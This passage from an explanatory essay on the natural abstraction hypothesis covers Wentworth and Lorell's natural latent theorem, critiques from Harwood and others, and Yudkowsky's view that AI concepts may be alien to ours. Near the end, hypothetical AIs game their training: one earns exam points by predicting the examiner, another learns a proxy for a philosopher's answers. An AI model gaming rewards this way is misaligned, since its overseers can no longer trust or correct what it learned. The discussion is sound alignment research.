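The theorem is that if Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then Bob's determines Alice's. The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same result. Her latent must therefore be independent of itself given that value, which is possible only if it is constant there. Since this holds for every value of Bob's latent, knowing his is enough to know hers. The proof requires Alice's and Bob's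 predictions to agree, because otherwise Bob might not expect Alice's two calculations to match.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent mediates, it must also be redundant for the guarantee to cover every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ adds nothing to what he knows about X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too.

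Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that the two parts still share once we know Bob's latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain, on average, for someone who sees only one part. The uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

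ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so knowing the bias must leave an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

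### Cutting the gear in half

To apply the theorem to the gear, we cut it into a left half and a right half with 50 patches each. The shared speed S mediates exactly, because once we know S, only unrelated noise remains in the two halves. But S is not exactly redundant. Either half gives S with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and no finite set of noisy readings can determine it exactly. Alice therefore needs a coarser variable.

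Suppose she records only whether the gear is fast (above its usual speed) or slow (below it). One half of the gear is usually enough to tell, except when the speed is close to the dividing line, and the average uncertainty is 0.15 bits. Bob can use any latent that makes the two halves independent. By the theorem, his latent must reduce the uncertainty about whether the gear is fast or slow from 1 bit to at most 0.29 bits. If the gear had 10,000 patches, this limit would be about 0.03 bits.

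Alice's variable is redundant but not a natural latent, because it is too coarse to mediate. The two halves share 2.34 bits of information, and 1.53 of these remain after she learns whether the gear is fast or slow. She could instead round the speed to the nearest whole unit, in units where the noise has variance 1. The mediation error then falls to 0.71 bits, but the redundancy error rises to 0.36 bits because the speed is more likely to fall near a dividing line. No step size makes both errors small. On a gear with many more patches, she could record the speed to more digits. The errors would be about the same size in bits but would matter less.

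The theorem's usefulness also depends on how the system is divided into parts. If X₁ is only patch 7 and X₂ only patch 57, the speed still mediates, but neither reading determines it even approximately. Bob can use the reading from patch 7 as his latent, which leaves half the variance in S unexplained. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here, even though the gear is the same. Wentworth and Lorell similarly say that splitting 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500 probably gives much better bounds than treating each roll as a separate part.

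### How often natural latents exist

The theorem does not show that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part with the same result and the parts are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell state that even an approximate natural latent does not always exist. Their main examples are a gas at equilibrium, repeated rolls of a die, and a process in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. In each case, something is constant across parts that are otherwise nearly unrelated, as the theorem requires. It is much harder to show that this holds for a wooden chair or a friendship.

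*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* calls natural latents "finicky" to find because the requirements are so strict. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an earlier essay by the same author, criticizes the choice of examples in this research and the hand-waving used to connect the mathematics to different kinds of concepts. Until researchers have worked through many ordinary objects in detail, the theorem is best treated as conditional. It gives a strong reason to expect translation where natural latents exist, but provides little evidence about how much of the world has them.

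The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also strict. The two error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy but not for imperfect agreement. Wentworth and Lorell raised this problem themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Bob is nearly certain that a system works one way but allows one chance in 2⁵⁰ that it works as Alice thinks. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are at most 50 bits worse than hers in total, which is tiny for a system that takes millions of bits to describe. Yet before he sees the evidence, almost all his predictions may rest on latents that have nothing to do with hers.

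Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since one short, decisive experiment can rightly overturn a theory along with its concepts. The sensitivity is more of a problem when one learner predicts much better than the other, as an advanced AI system might. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts in question, so a person and a machine could share a natural latent for gears while disagreeing completely about the stock market.

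### From containing a concept to using it

Bob's latent can determine Alice's without Bob using her concept. If he stores all 100 readings from the gear, anyone can calculate the average from his records, and the theorem is satisfied. But Bob may never calculate the average himself, and storing every reading is the correct but inefficient option in Wentworth's argument. The theorem shows what an adequate model must contain, but the explanation of why a learner would pick that part out has to come from Wentworth's argument about efficiency and correctness.

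Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons to expect convergence, although they note that it was not the paper's main focus. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least the same information. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should therefore tend to send the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so a system whose reasoning must survive the loss of any one input should tend to track it. They offer both reasons as intuitive expectations, not as theorems about trained systems.

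In the AXRP interview, Wentworth admitted that a system could behave optimally without using natural abstractions. It could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in between. But he expected training and evolution to favour natural abstractions, because both tend to find solutions that many nearby settings of the system share, and solutions that still work when the data change slightly. Filan mentioned a possibly related finding that neural networks can memorise random images with random labels, but take somewhat longer to do so than to learn real ones. This shows that structure in the data makes learning easier, but not that two networks will represent the structure in the same way.

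Wentworth's more recent writing treats this as an open problem. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, from November 2025, distinguishes three possible reasons why agents favour some concepts over others. The concepts may translate well between learners, the environment may single them out, or minds under many kinds of training may converge on them. The 2025 theorem is about the first reason, and the gas illustrates the second. For the third, Wentworth sketches a conjecture that the overwhelming majority of good settings for a neural network pass information between its parts in similar formats, though he says it might be false. Ideally, he would like to develop all three and show that they give the same answer.

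In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he calls natural latents a major foothold but says that he and Lorell now focus mainly on finding the next one. Natural latents might identify which variables belong in a law about gases, for example, but they reveal little about the law itself or how a learner would represent it. How networks represent the structure of their environment is even less settled. One approach he describes is to train networks with different architectures on images or video, work out what each represents, and look for what they have in common.

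A commenter on the plan doubted that counting good settings would predict what a network learns, because training explores only a small neighbourhood at a time. If a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all are in place, the search time is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn the pieces in groups of at most 50, each of which helps a little, the time is exponential only in 50. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously but gave a known hard case, in which a network must learn whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. Anyone who knows the subset can answer with a quick count. But when the bits are random, knowing only part of the subset gives no clue to the answer, so training can't find the subset by gradual improvement.

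A concept can therefore be correct and take little computation to use, but be almost impossible to learn. The average speed of the gear is easy to learn, because a learner that starts with patch 7 can reduce the variance of its prediction from 1.5 to 1.33 by adding patch 8, and each further patch reduces it a little further. Redundancy makes such gradual progress more likely, because a learner can work out a redundant quantity from any one part of the system. Redundancy does not guarantee progress, since the calculation within each part could be as hard to discover as the hidden subset.

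## The view that agreement comes from similarity among the learners

Many critics of the hypothesis accept that learners often arrive at the same concepts but dispute the reason. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood attributes this agreement "almost entirely" to similarities between the learners. If he is right, agreement between two similar learners is little evidence of which concepts a very different learner would arrive at.

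Harwood collected cases in which two learners end up with different concepts, and asked whether a defender would count them against the hypothesis. If a learner with a colour camera forms a concept of blue and one with a black-and-white camera doesn't, a defender would attribute the difference to the cameras. One of the Sentinelese, an isolated island people, presumably has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one. If he moved to a city, programmed on a laptop ten hours a day and still had no concept of one, that would be a real problem for the idea that "laptop" is natural. A tarantula wouldn't form a concept of Bulgaria however many lectures on Bulgarian history it was exposed to, because it doesn't have the brain for it. Mice presumably have a concept for the vibrations of a cat creeping up behind them, but people have never needed one.

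Each excuse is reasonable but adds a condition. To agree, learners now need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, so the hypothesis no longer covers "a wide variety" of learners. Harwood warns that this comes close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that learners agree if they are identical in every respect.

Wentworth doesn't excuse capable, general-purpose learners for differences in goals or constraints, so much depends on whether goals really do change concepts.

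### The pixel game

To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board and can only move a cursor one pixel at a time or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps the player receives its score, and a new game begins from a random board.

System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. It could play perfectly with 72 instructions, two for each pixel: one for when it is white and one for when it is black. It could also play perfectly with four: flip white pixels and leave black ones in the top half, and flip black pixels and leave white ones in the bottom half. Training that penalises long programs favours the shorter one, which depends on the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half".

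System B has the same design, view and penalty for long programs, but it scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the middle 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects it to learn "rim" and "middle square", and to have no use for halves.

The two pairs of concepts are statistically independent. The middle square covers 16 of the board's 36 pixels and 8 of the 18 in the top half, which is four ninths in both cases, so knowing that a pixel is in the top half doesn't help predict whether it is in the middle square. A board with a perfect score under A's rule scores 18 out of 36 under B's, the average for a random board.

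Harwood offers this as a thought experiment, and his prediction is plausible. A defender can reply that the board isn't a fair test because its starting colours are random, so no pixel gives any information about another. As with the gear whose patches all move independently, there is no information at a distance for a summary to contain. The game shows that goals determine the concepts where the world doesn't supply any, which isn't enough to support Harwood's claim.

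On a different board, the players would share the concepts that come from the board but still differ in those that come from their goals. Suppose a coin toss for each half decides whether it starts mostly black or mostly white, and each pixel has a 90 per cent chance of taking its half's majority colour. Suppose also that players see only the pixel under the cursor and have too few moves to visit them all. Two pixels in the same half now match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for two pixels in different halves. System B can use a few readings from each half to work out where its flips will help most, so it has a reason to learn "top half" even though its scoring rule doesn't mention halves. It still needs "middle square", which A can do without.

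One of Harwood's commenters instead asked what counts as part of nature. If nature is only the board, none of the four concepts is natural, because they come from the scoring rules. If nature includes the player's goal, the halves are natural when A plays and the middle square is natural when B plays. If both systems play on one board, all four are natural, because each player is part of the other's environment. Under this last definition, naturalness depends on who else is playing, and A has no reason to learn "middle square" when playing alone.

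A similar problem arises outside the game with honeybees, which use a dance to tell the hive where food is. A defender might say that people can easily learn what the dance means. Harwood answers that only people who set out to understand bees learn it, and that it took them years. The same commenter accepted this but distinguished the concept of distance from the units used to measure it. Other cultures have measured length in yards or cubits, so if history ran again people would probably not end up with the metre, but they would still have a concept of distance. Likewise, the distance at which bees switch from one dance to another may matter only to bees.

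### Repairing the hypothesis

Harwood suggests four ways to repair the hypothesis, and a defender could combine them. The simplest is to include the conditions on senses, environments, constraints and goals in the hypothesis itself, which makes it easier to defend but much less interesting.

A defender could also make the weaker claim that some natural abstractions exist, without saying which. Harwood would then ask for an example, expecting to be able to design a learner without it. Commenters proposed the counting numbers, "atom", "food" and "agent". A single learner without a concept would be only weak evidence against the claim, because nearly every capable learner could still have the concept, although "nearly every" has little meaning until someone specifies how to count learners.

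Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood helped inspire the essay, suggested a way to measure the similarity instead. He proposed that small changes to a learner's goals might alter its concepts only slightly, and that altering them a lot might take exponentially different goals. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work on it.

We can make this measurement roughly in the pixel game. The ideal boards for A and B differ in 18 pixels, so we can turn A's scoring rule into B's by changing the preferred colour of those pixels one at a time. After k changes, a player that thinks only in halves can score 36 − k, and one that thinks only in terms of the middle square can score 18 + k. Halves stay ahead for the first eight changes, tie at the ninth with 27 points each, and then fall behind. A player with room for only one of these concepts would therefore keep halves while its goals changed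 over almost a quarter of the board, and then switch abruptly to the middle square. Its choice of concept is somewhat stable, but the stability is far from exponential. The game also doesn't show how different real goals tend to be.

The remaining repair is to give up convergence. The universe would still have an objective set of abstractions, but learners might fail to find them. For example, general relativity could be the correct way to think about gravity even though many agents never learn it, because they don't care about gravity or can't do the mathematics. Restoring convergence would require proving that agents must use the objective set to achieve their goals.

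Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that see the full state of their environment and follow a deterministic policy. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a model of how the environment works, in the form of a good estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. The theorem requires a range of goals because on a simple task an agent may succeed by always doing the same thing. The good regulator theorem of 1970 also held that successful control requires a model, but Nayebi points out that in such simple cases this "model" can be trivial.

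The newer theorem still doesn't prove what Harwood asked for. In the pixel game, it implies that an agent must contain the rule for how moves and flips change the board. Two players that can each produce any pattern on demand would agree about that rule. But the rule applies equally to all 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible patterns, so it favours neither halves nor squares. A theorem about abstractions would have to show that capable agents also simplify their models in the same way.

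### Pressure and the single molecule

A gas is a harder case for the critics than a random board, because a gas has a good summary. In 2024 another researcher asked Wentworth whether pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. An observer who cared about the exact position of one molecule might have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for this observer. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise almost everything that the gas's earlier state reveals about its state a while later, and the molecule's position is part of that later state. He mentioned an exception for an observer who cares only about a fine detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the position. Nobody can predict that digit better than by guessing, so such an observer needs no abstractions.

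The questioner thought that the same was true of the molecule's position in general. The gas's molecules are interchangeable, so the pressure doesn't indicate which part of the box a particular one is in. If a one-litre box is divided into 1,000 cubes of one cubic centimetre, the molecule has about one chance in 1,000 of being in any given cube a minute from now, whatever the pressure is now. If the measurements contain no information about the position, every summary of them meets Wentworth's definition, even an empty one, so pressure is sufficient for this observer but not necessary.

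Wentworth answered that observers cannot choose which variables to track, because their instruments determine which states of the gas they can tell apart. Since those instruments have limited precision and the gas is chaotic, the only information left to use is pressure, temperature and volume, and observers can only choose to discard more. The questioner then restated the point, saying that if instruments determine what can serve as a summary, an observer with other instruments might have other natural abstractions. An observer with other goals might too, if an abstraction is a summary for one particular question. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

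Both therefore accept that naturalness depends on the observer in principle, but how much it depends varies from system to system. Suppose each collision in the gas multiplies an error in a molecule's position by 100. An instrument that is more precise by ten decimal digits would extend the forecast by only five collisions. A molecule in air collides several billion times a second, so five collisions take about a nanosecond, and observers with very different instruments would still use the same summary for the gas a second later. The observer's senses matter more in less chaotic systems. An animal that can sense infrared can follow warm prey all night, while one that can't may not know the prey is there.

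Wentworth expects even these differences to shrink as learners become more capable. He compares many goals to a game in which the players don't find out how to win until near the end. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which will help under almost any rule. Learners with such goals benefit from being able to learn new abstractions when they need them. In the pixel game, a player who didn't yet know the rule would practise making any pattern, and would learn "top half" or "middle square" once it heard the rule.

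The questioner came to find it reasonable that learners that build new instruments, such as thermal cameras, would end up tracking much the same things whatever senses they started with. The route each learner took might still make some difference. The questioner wanted a quantitative argument that this difference would be small, but neither person in the discussion had one.

A reader of the exchange objected that the world limits which abstractions are any good. Pressure affects a great deal, whereas a centre point of America, defined as having half the population on each side, explains very little. The questioner doubted that breadth of influence could single out pressure, because if every possible way of grouping the gas's states counts, one can always construct as many groupings for one variable to predict as for another.

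This is a good objection to any definition that only counts what a variable predicts. But nearly all of those groupings are arbitrary lists of molecular arrangements, too long to write down, let alone measure or act on. If we count only the questions that some observer could ask and check, pressure stands out again. However, the definition now mentions observers, and its strength depends on how broad a class of them it covers. The questioner had considered a similar definition, in which a natural abstraction is a good summary for most observers and goals on average, and noted that it would be of little use if different observers had very different summaries.

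### Sharks, dolphins and squid

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains agreement by analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid, which hunt in the same seas but have no spine, look very different. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) is an earlier example of the comparison with AI.

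On this account, learners converge on a concept when they face similar pressures in similar environments and there are not too many good solutions. The most widespread pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing an apple atom by atom takes around 10²⁵ numbers, but its position, its momentum and a few other variables are often enough. Aliens should therefore have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of an object, as we do. Those that live at roughly our scale probably also have concepts like liquids, containers and tools. According to the essay, agreement about apples, chairs, money and promises is likely mainly with aliens that study the Earth or learn from human data, as today's AI models do.

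The analogy is partly compatible with Wentworth's view. Water resists a blunt body more than a streamlined one whether or not anything is swimming, so sharks and dolphins converge partly because of the water. This lends some support to the commenter who saw little difference between the two hypotheses because the main pressures are nearly universal. The main disagreement is about features the learners share, as sharks and dolphins share a spine. If learners agree only because they share a feature that other capable learners lack, the concept is convergent but not natural. The essay's main example is the image classifier, which usually recognises the same objects as people but can mistake an apple for a toaster after changes to the image too slight for people to notice. Changing the classifier's architecture brings its judgements much closer to ours.

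Philosophers of biology face the same problem with convergent evolution. Some cases of convergence suggest that evolution would produce a feature again if it started over. Others occur among lineages that inherited the same starting materials, and these are much weaker evidence of what evolution would do with different ones. Two neural networks of similar design trained on the same websites are more like the second kind of case.

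Agreement between very different learners is much stronger evidence for the world-based view than agreement between similar ones. Suppose, for illustration, that if the world-based view is true, two learners have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on a concept, however different they are. If the similarity-based view is true, the chance is 90 per cent for similar learners and 20 per cent for very different ones. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely and sees two similar learners agree should raise their confidence in the world-based view from 50 to only about 51 per cent. If the two learners are very different, it should rise to about 83 per cent. Adding another hundred similar learners would not help much, because whatever made the first two agree probably affects the rest.

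*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues) uses the evolutionary framing to compare 630 AI models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The models include language and vision models and vary greatly in size. But language models learn from human writing and the photographs show scenes on a human scale, so even perfect agreement would fit either view.

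A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested a more direct comparison, which is to train one learner on another's answers and see whether both extend those answers to new cases in the same way. If the two have very different architectures and still generalise alike, their agreement can't come from the architecture. It could still come from the choice of examples, so the experimenter would have to vary those too.

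The commenters also argued about whether similarity is objective. If concepts are clusters of similar things, they depend on how one measures similarity. Two colours can be close together when described by their red, green and blue components but far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concluded that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires a natural way of measuring similarity, while the convergent version needs only learners that happen to measure it in the same way.

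Another replied that information theory avoids the problem. If dots come from two sources, and someone smoothly stretches and bends the picture until no clusters are visible, the information about which source each dot came from is still there, because a reversible change of coordinates destroys none of it. This shows that a concept can exist in the data without a privileged set of coordinates, but not that learners will find it, since one learner may easily untangle a picture that another can't.

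### Choices in thermodynamics

Some critics go further and argue that even a gas cannot be summarized without human choices. In their view, getting from particles to thermodynamics takes decisions that physics alone does not determine.

One of these concerns entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so the number of arrangements is infinite unless a physicist divides the possibilities into cells and counts those. The size of a cell is arbitrary in classical physics, but as long as the number of molecules stays the same, this choice does not affect the differences in entropy that physicists use to work out which way a process will run. Halving the cell size for each of N molecules multiplies the count by 2ᴺ, which adds N k ln 2 to the entropy of every state of the gas, where k is Boltzmann's constant.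 This amount cancels when the physicist subtracts one state's entropy from another's.

It matters more which arrangements look the same to an observer. For example, suppose a box has a partition in the middle and half a mole of gas on each side, and the two gases differ only in a way that Ann can detect and Ben cannot. When someone removes the partition, Ann sees two gases mix irreversibly, while Ben sees nothing happen. With membranes that let through only one of the gases, Ann could have extracted up to about 1,700 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature. Ann and Ben assign different entropy changes to the same event, and each is right about what they can measure and do.

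This only partly supports the critics. Ann and Ben agree about the energy, the volume and the total number of molecules. Ann also uses the composition, but this doesn't conflict with Ben's variables, and he could add it to them if she lent him a membrane.

The critics also point out that the laws governing particles work equally well in reverse. To explain why entropy rises towards the future, physicists have to add an assumption, usually that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. This is a substantial assumption about the world, but observers can't each choose a different one, since they all have the same past.

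Another objection is that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property. In a simple gas it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but light has a temperature too and contains no molecules, so the critics ask what temperature summarises. A potter's kiln suggests an answer. In a kiln that has settled, a probe in the hot air and a sensor that measures the glow give the same reading. Anyone can recover the temperature from either the air or the light, which is the redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent. The variety of things that can have a temperature is therefore closer to evidence for the hypothesis than against it.

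A harder problem for the hypothesis is that physics uses different theories at different scales, and one theory often does not turn smoothly into another as the scale changes. Light behaves like a bundle of rays when its wavelength is very short compared with the objects around it. But where rays crowd together, as in the bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while wave theory gives a finite answer. Physicists explain the pattern using ideas from both. Someone who began with rays and collected ever better data would not gradually arrive at the idea of waves. The critics infer that learners operating at different scales could have concepts that never merge into one system. That would count against a single list of natural abstractions for all learners, though two learners at the same scale could still have strong reasons to agree.

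### Data on a human scale

The same critics suggest that today's AI models agree because they learn from similar human-made data and share a preference for simple solutions. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built to suit human eyes, and language models learn from text about things that interest people. Both might acquire a concept of a car because people depict and describe cars in similar ways. If this explanation is right, a model trained only on quantum simulations or maps of galaxies could form concepts with no human counterpart. Pooling all such datasets would not produce a neutral sample of reality either, because human instruments and theories shaped each of them.

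Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similarity among powerful models than among weak ones. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Both views can accommodate this trend. If shared data produced agreement by itself, one might expect weak models trained on the same data to agree just as well. But a more powerful model also learns more about the human slant of its data, so shared data could also explain the trend.

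The best reply to the critics is that people decide what goes into the data but not how most of those things behave. A photographer chooses to photograph a car, but isn't the reason that the shape of its right side can be inferred from its left. If human selection only leaves things out, models will lack some concepts, which the hypothesis allows. Selection could explain the models' agreement about cars only if it added structure that cars do not have. It does add structure in some cases. For example, stories about the constellations could teach two models to group the same stars, even if those stars are far apart in space.

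Agreement also appears among models trained on scientific data rather than everyday photographs. Models of small molecules develop similar representations even when some learn from chemical formulas written as text and others from the positions of atoms in three dimensions. Many of these models become more alike as they improve. Chemists chose the molecules and built the instruments, so the critics' point about human data still applies in a weaker form. But human habits seem unlikely to explain why the same groupings are useful for predicting both a formula and the forces between atoms.

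One reader of the critics' argument reported experiments that partly support each side. A model that learned which items occur together memorised a small collection of text, reaching 97 per cent accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. With a collection too large to memorise, the same design reached only about 43 per cent but formed concepts that worked on novels it had never seen. The world's structure was evidently not enough to produce transferable concepts without pressure to compress. But shuffling the order of events removed 95 per cent of the signal, so the model had learned something about how events follow one another, beyond which items were common.

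Experimenters could test the critics' explanation more directly by varying the factors that the critics think cause the agreement. They could place microphones, radar and vibration sensors at random, so that no person frames the scenes, and give the recordings to learners with different architectures and goals. If those learners still separated cars from lorries, human photographers could not be the reason. People would still have designed the sensors, but the experimenters could vary those too and see which concepts the learners stopped forming after each change.

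## The view that powerful AI will think in concepts foreign to ours

If learners agree mainly because they resemble one another, an AI that has little in common with people could form concepts that people don't have. Readers often attribute the starkest version of this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but his own writing is more mixed.

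### Yudkowsky's own statements

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this view starkly in item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its billions of internal numbers are hard to read, but he thought that even someone who could see past them would very likely find little that translated into human thinking. He gave part of the reason in item 32, where he argued that words trace only the surface of human thought, so a system that learns to imitate our words doesn't thereby copy the thinking underneath.

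Item 21 points toward convergence instead. In it, Yudkowsky argues that questions about what the environment is really like have close to a single answer, because wrong predictions conflict with what is observed and training then corrects them. Items 21 and 33 could both be true, since two learners can make the same predictions with different latent variables. In the preamble to the original version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also called the list "individual rants" and admitted that he wasn't particularly happy with it, which is a reason not to rely too much on the wording of one item.

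Wentworth relied a good deal on item 33 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He was looking for one small difference in belief that would explain most of his larger disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI to use foreign concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave this view a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. To show what would follow from it, he imagined that a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's own terms would be too long to fit inside the AI. He called this an oversimplification. In the more realistic version, the translation would fit but be long, so installing it would require great precision.

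Yudkowsky's reply in the comments grants more than item 33 does.

| Kind of concept | What Yudkowsky expects to find in an AI |
|---|---|
| Concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron" | Noticeable overlap with ours |
| Concepts about what one can do with things | A growing mismatch |
| Concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand" | Much larger differences, and perhaps no counterpart at all |

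He also guessed that they disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intend. He doubts that it can, even if a fairly short translation exists. Wentworth replied that he doubts this too, so it could hardly be what they disagree about.

Several commenters thought Wentworth had misread Yudkowsky. One suggested that the AI's planning and goals would be what was foreign, whatever its model of the world was like. Another, who used to work at MIRI, recalled being less optimistic than Yudkowsky that an AI would keep a stable concept of, for example, the carbon atoms in a diamond. On this evidence, Yudkowsky accepts weak versions of human-compatibility and convergence and rejects the strong ones.

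Item 33 was also a claim about existing models. One commenter thought interpretability research had refuted it, because researchers had split the activity of large language models into separate features and found many that people recognise, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that was close to those for Alcatraz and San Francisco. The first author of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 replied that this evidence was easy to overrate. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it was inactive for most uses of the word and turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". That is still a human concept, but he expected many features to have no simple explanation.

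### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky calls a concept reflective if its boundary depends on the thinker's own internals and not only on facts about the environment. "Heavy" is a mild example. Suppose a person calls a box heavy above 20 kilograms and a robot does so above 200. Both track mass, and the robot can use "heavy" in the person's sense once it knows how strong the person is. "Easy to understand" is harder to translate because it may not correspond to any single quantity. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might have no counterpart to effort and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He acknowledged that this particular concept could be general enough to have a counterpart anyway.

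He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. One answer in the thread explained that this is because much of what people value consists of their own experiences, such as delight or freedom from pain, and because they also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the universe has to consider itself only if it is blue. The *AI alignment* page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the field, has a related term, the "Humean degree of freedom". A concept has one if its intuitive borders depend on our values, which makes the concept less natural for an AI to learn.

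It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. Someone in the thread listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not. A commenter objected to "marriage", because after a divorce and a Catholic annulment a priest may hold that two people were never married, while their friends say they were.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people are part of the AI's environment. Some of our concepts depend on facts about ourselves, like the person's strength in the example of the box, but for an AI that studies us, these are facts about the outside world. One commenter expected any AI that predicts human affairs to represent human values explicitly, because treating people as if they pursue goals saves a lot of computation. The AI might even represent what people would value after more thought, since this could help it predict them, much as knowing the right answer to a mathematics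 problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The reply works only if human values have a reasonably compact description. Another commenter doubted this, because people's stated values conflict with their behavior, and neither extends coherently to very unfamiliar circumstances.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make a related argument about drives in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a capable mind has to seek out information but doesn't have to feel curious. It can estimate the likely value of a piece of information and investigate when that outweighs the effort, with some allowance for kinds of oddities that have proved useful before. It also doesn't need boredom to make it try new things. For example, a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake might use up a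 whole galaxy trying every plausible variety, then eat the best one until the end of time.

The cheesecake eater would know that people find this boring, but it wouldn't care. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore assume that an AI would lack the drive to avoid boredom, not that it would lack the concept. They also think that minds with many different starting points might come to calculate the value of information in much the same way, which is a prediction of convergence, although on a method that people mostly don't use.

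The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a reply to the book, thinks that understanding and motivation are harder to separate. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current AIs have to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. Carlsmith argues that learning a concept this early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants, although an AI can still know what honesty is without wanting to be honest. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim human motivations directly at genetic fitness.

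### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In the same thread, Wentworth gave an extreme example of an AI that could predict people without using any of their concepts. It models the whole world in quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles. Its model contains people, in the sense that it simulates every particle in them, but it doesn't use the concepts "person" or "promise" in its reasoning. To instruct it in its own terms, someone would have to specify what they wanted at the level of quantum fields. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this and said he was playing devil's advocate.

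A commenter thought that such an AI would still need our concepts to hold a conversation or pass a physics exam. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that the AI could simulate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker might make, then pick the sound with the best result. In the exam, it could work out which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points, without considering what the question meant.

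The commenter then asked why the AI's concepts would matter if it did everything so well, and suggested that people could ask it to improve a company in ways that they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that the AI would pursue its own versions of "company" and "accept", which might match ours in familiar situations but differ in new ones.

Another participant described how this could happen in training, using the example of an AI rewarded for matching a philosopher's answers. The AI could get full reward by working out what he believes, by predicting the sound waves in his part of the room, or by predicting the contents of a computer memory that holds his works. These methods give the same answers until the philosopher leaves or someone reuses the memory. After that, nobody supplies the right answer, so an AI that learned the wrong method isn't corrected. If the natural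 abstraction hypothesis is true, the AI is more likely to learn to work out his beliefs, because "belief" is already one of the concepts it thinks in.

A sceptic gave three reasons to worry less. An AI that routinely simulates people could simulate the philosopher and ask him, whether or not he was in the room. Training on huge amounts of English would also reward a good translation between the AI's internal model and English. The sceptic's third reason was that the trouble comes from the AI's near-omniscience, not its strange concepts. This is at least partly right. "The sound in this room" is an ordinary human concept, and an AI that thought as we do could also learn the wrong rule. Foreign concepts would make the mistake harder to find, because people inspecting the AI would not understand what they were looking at.

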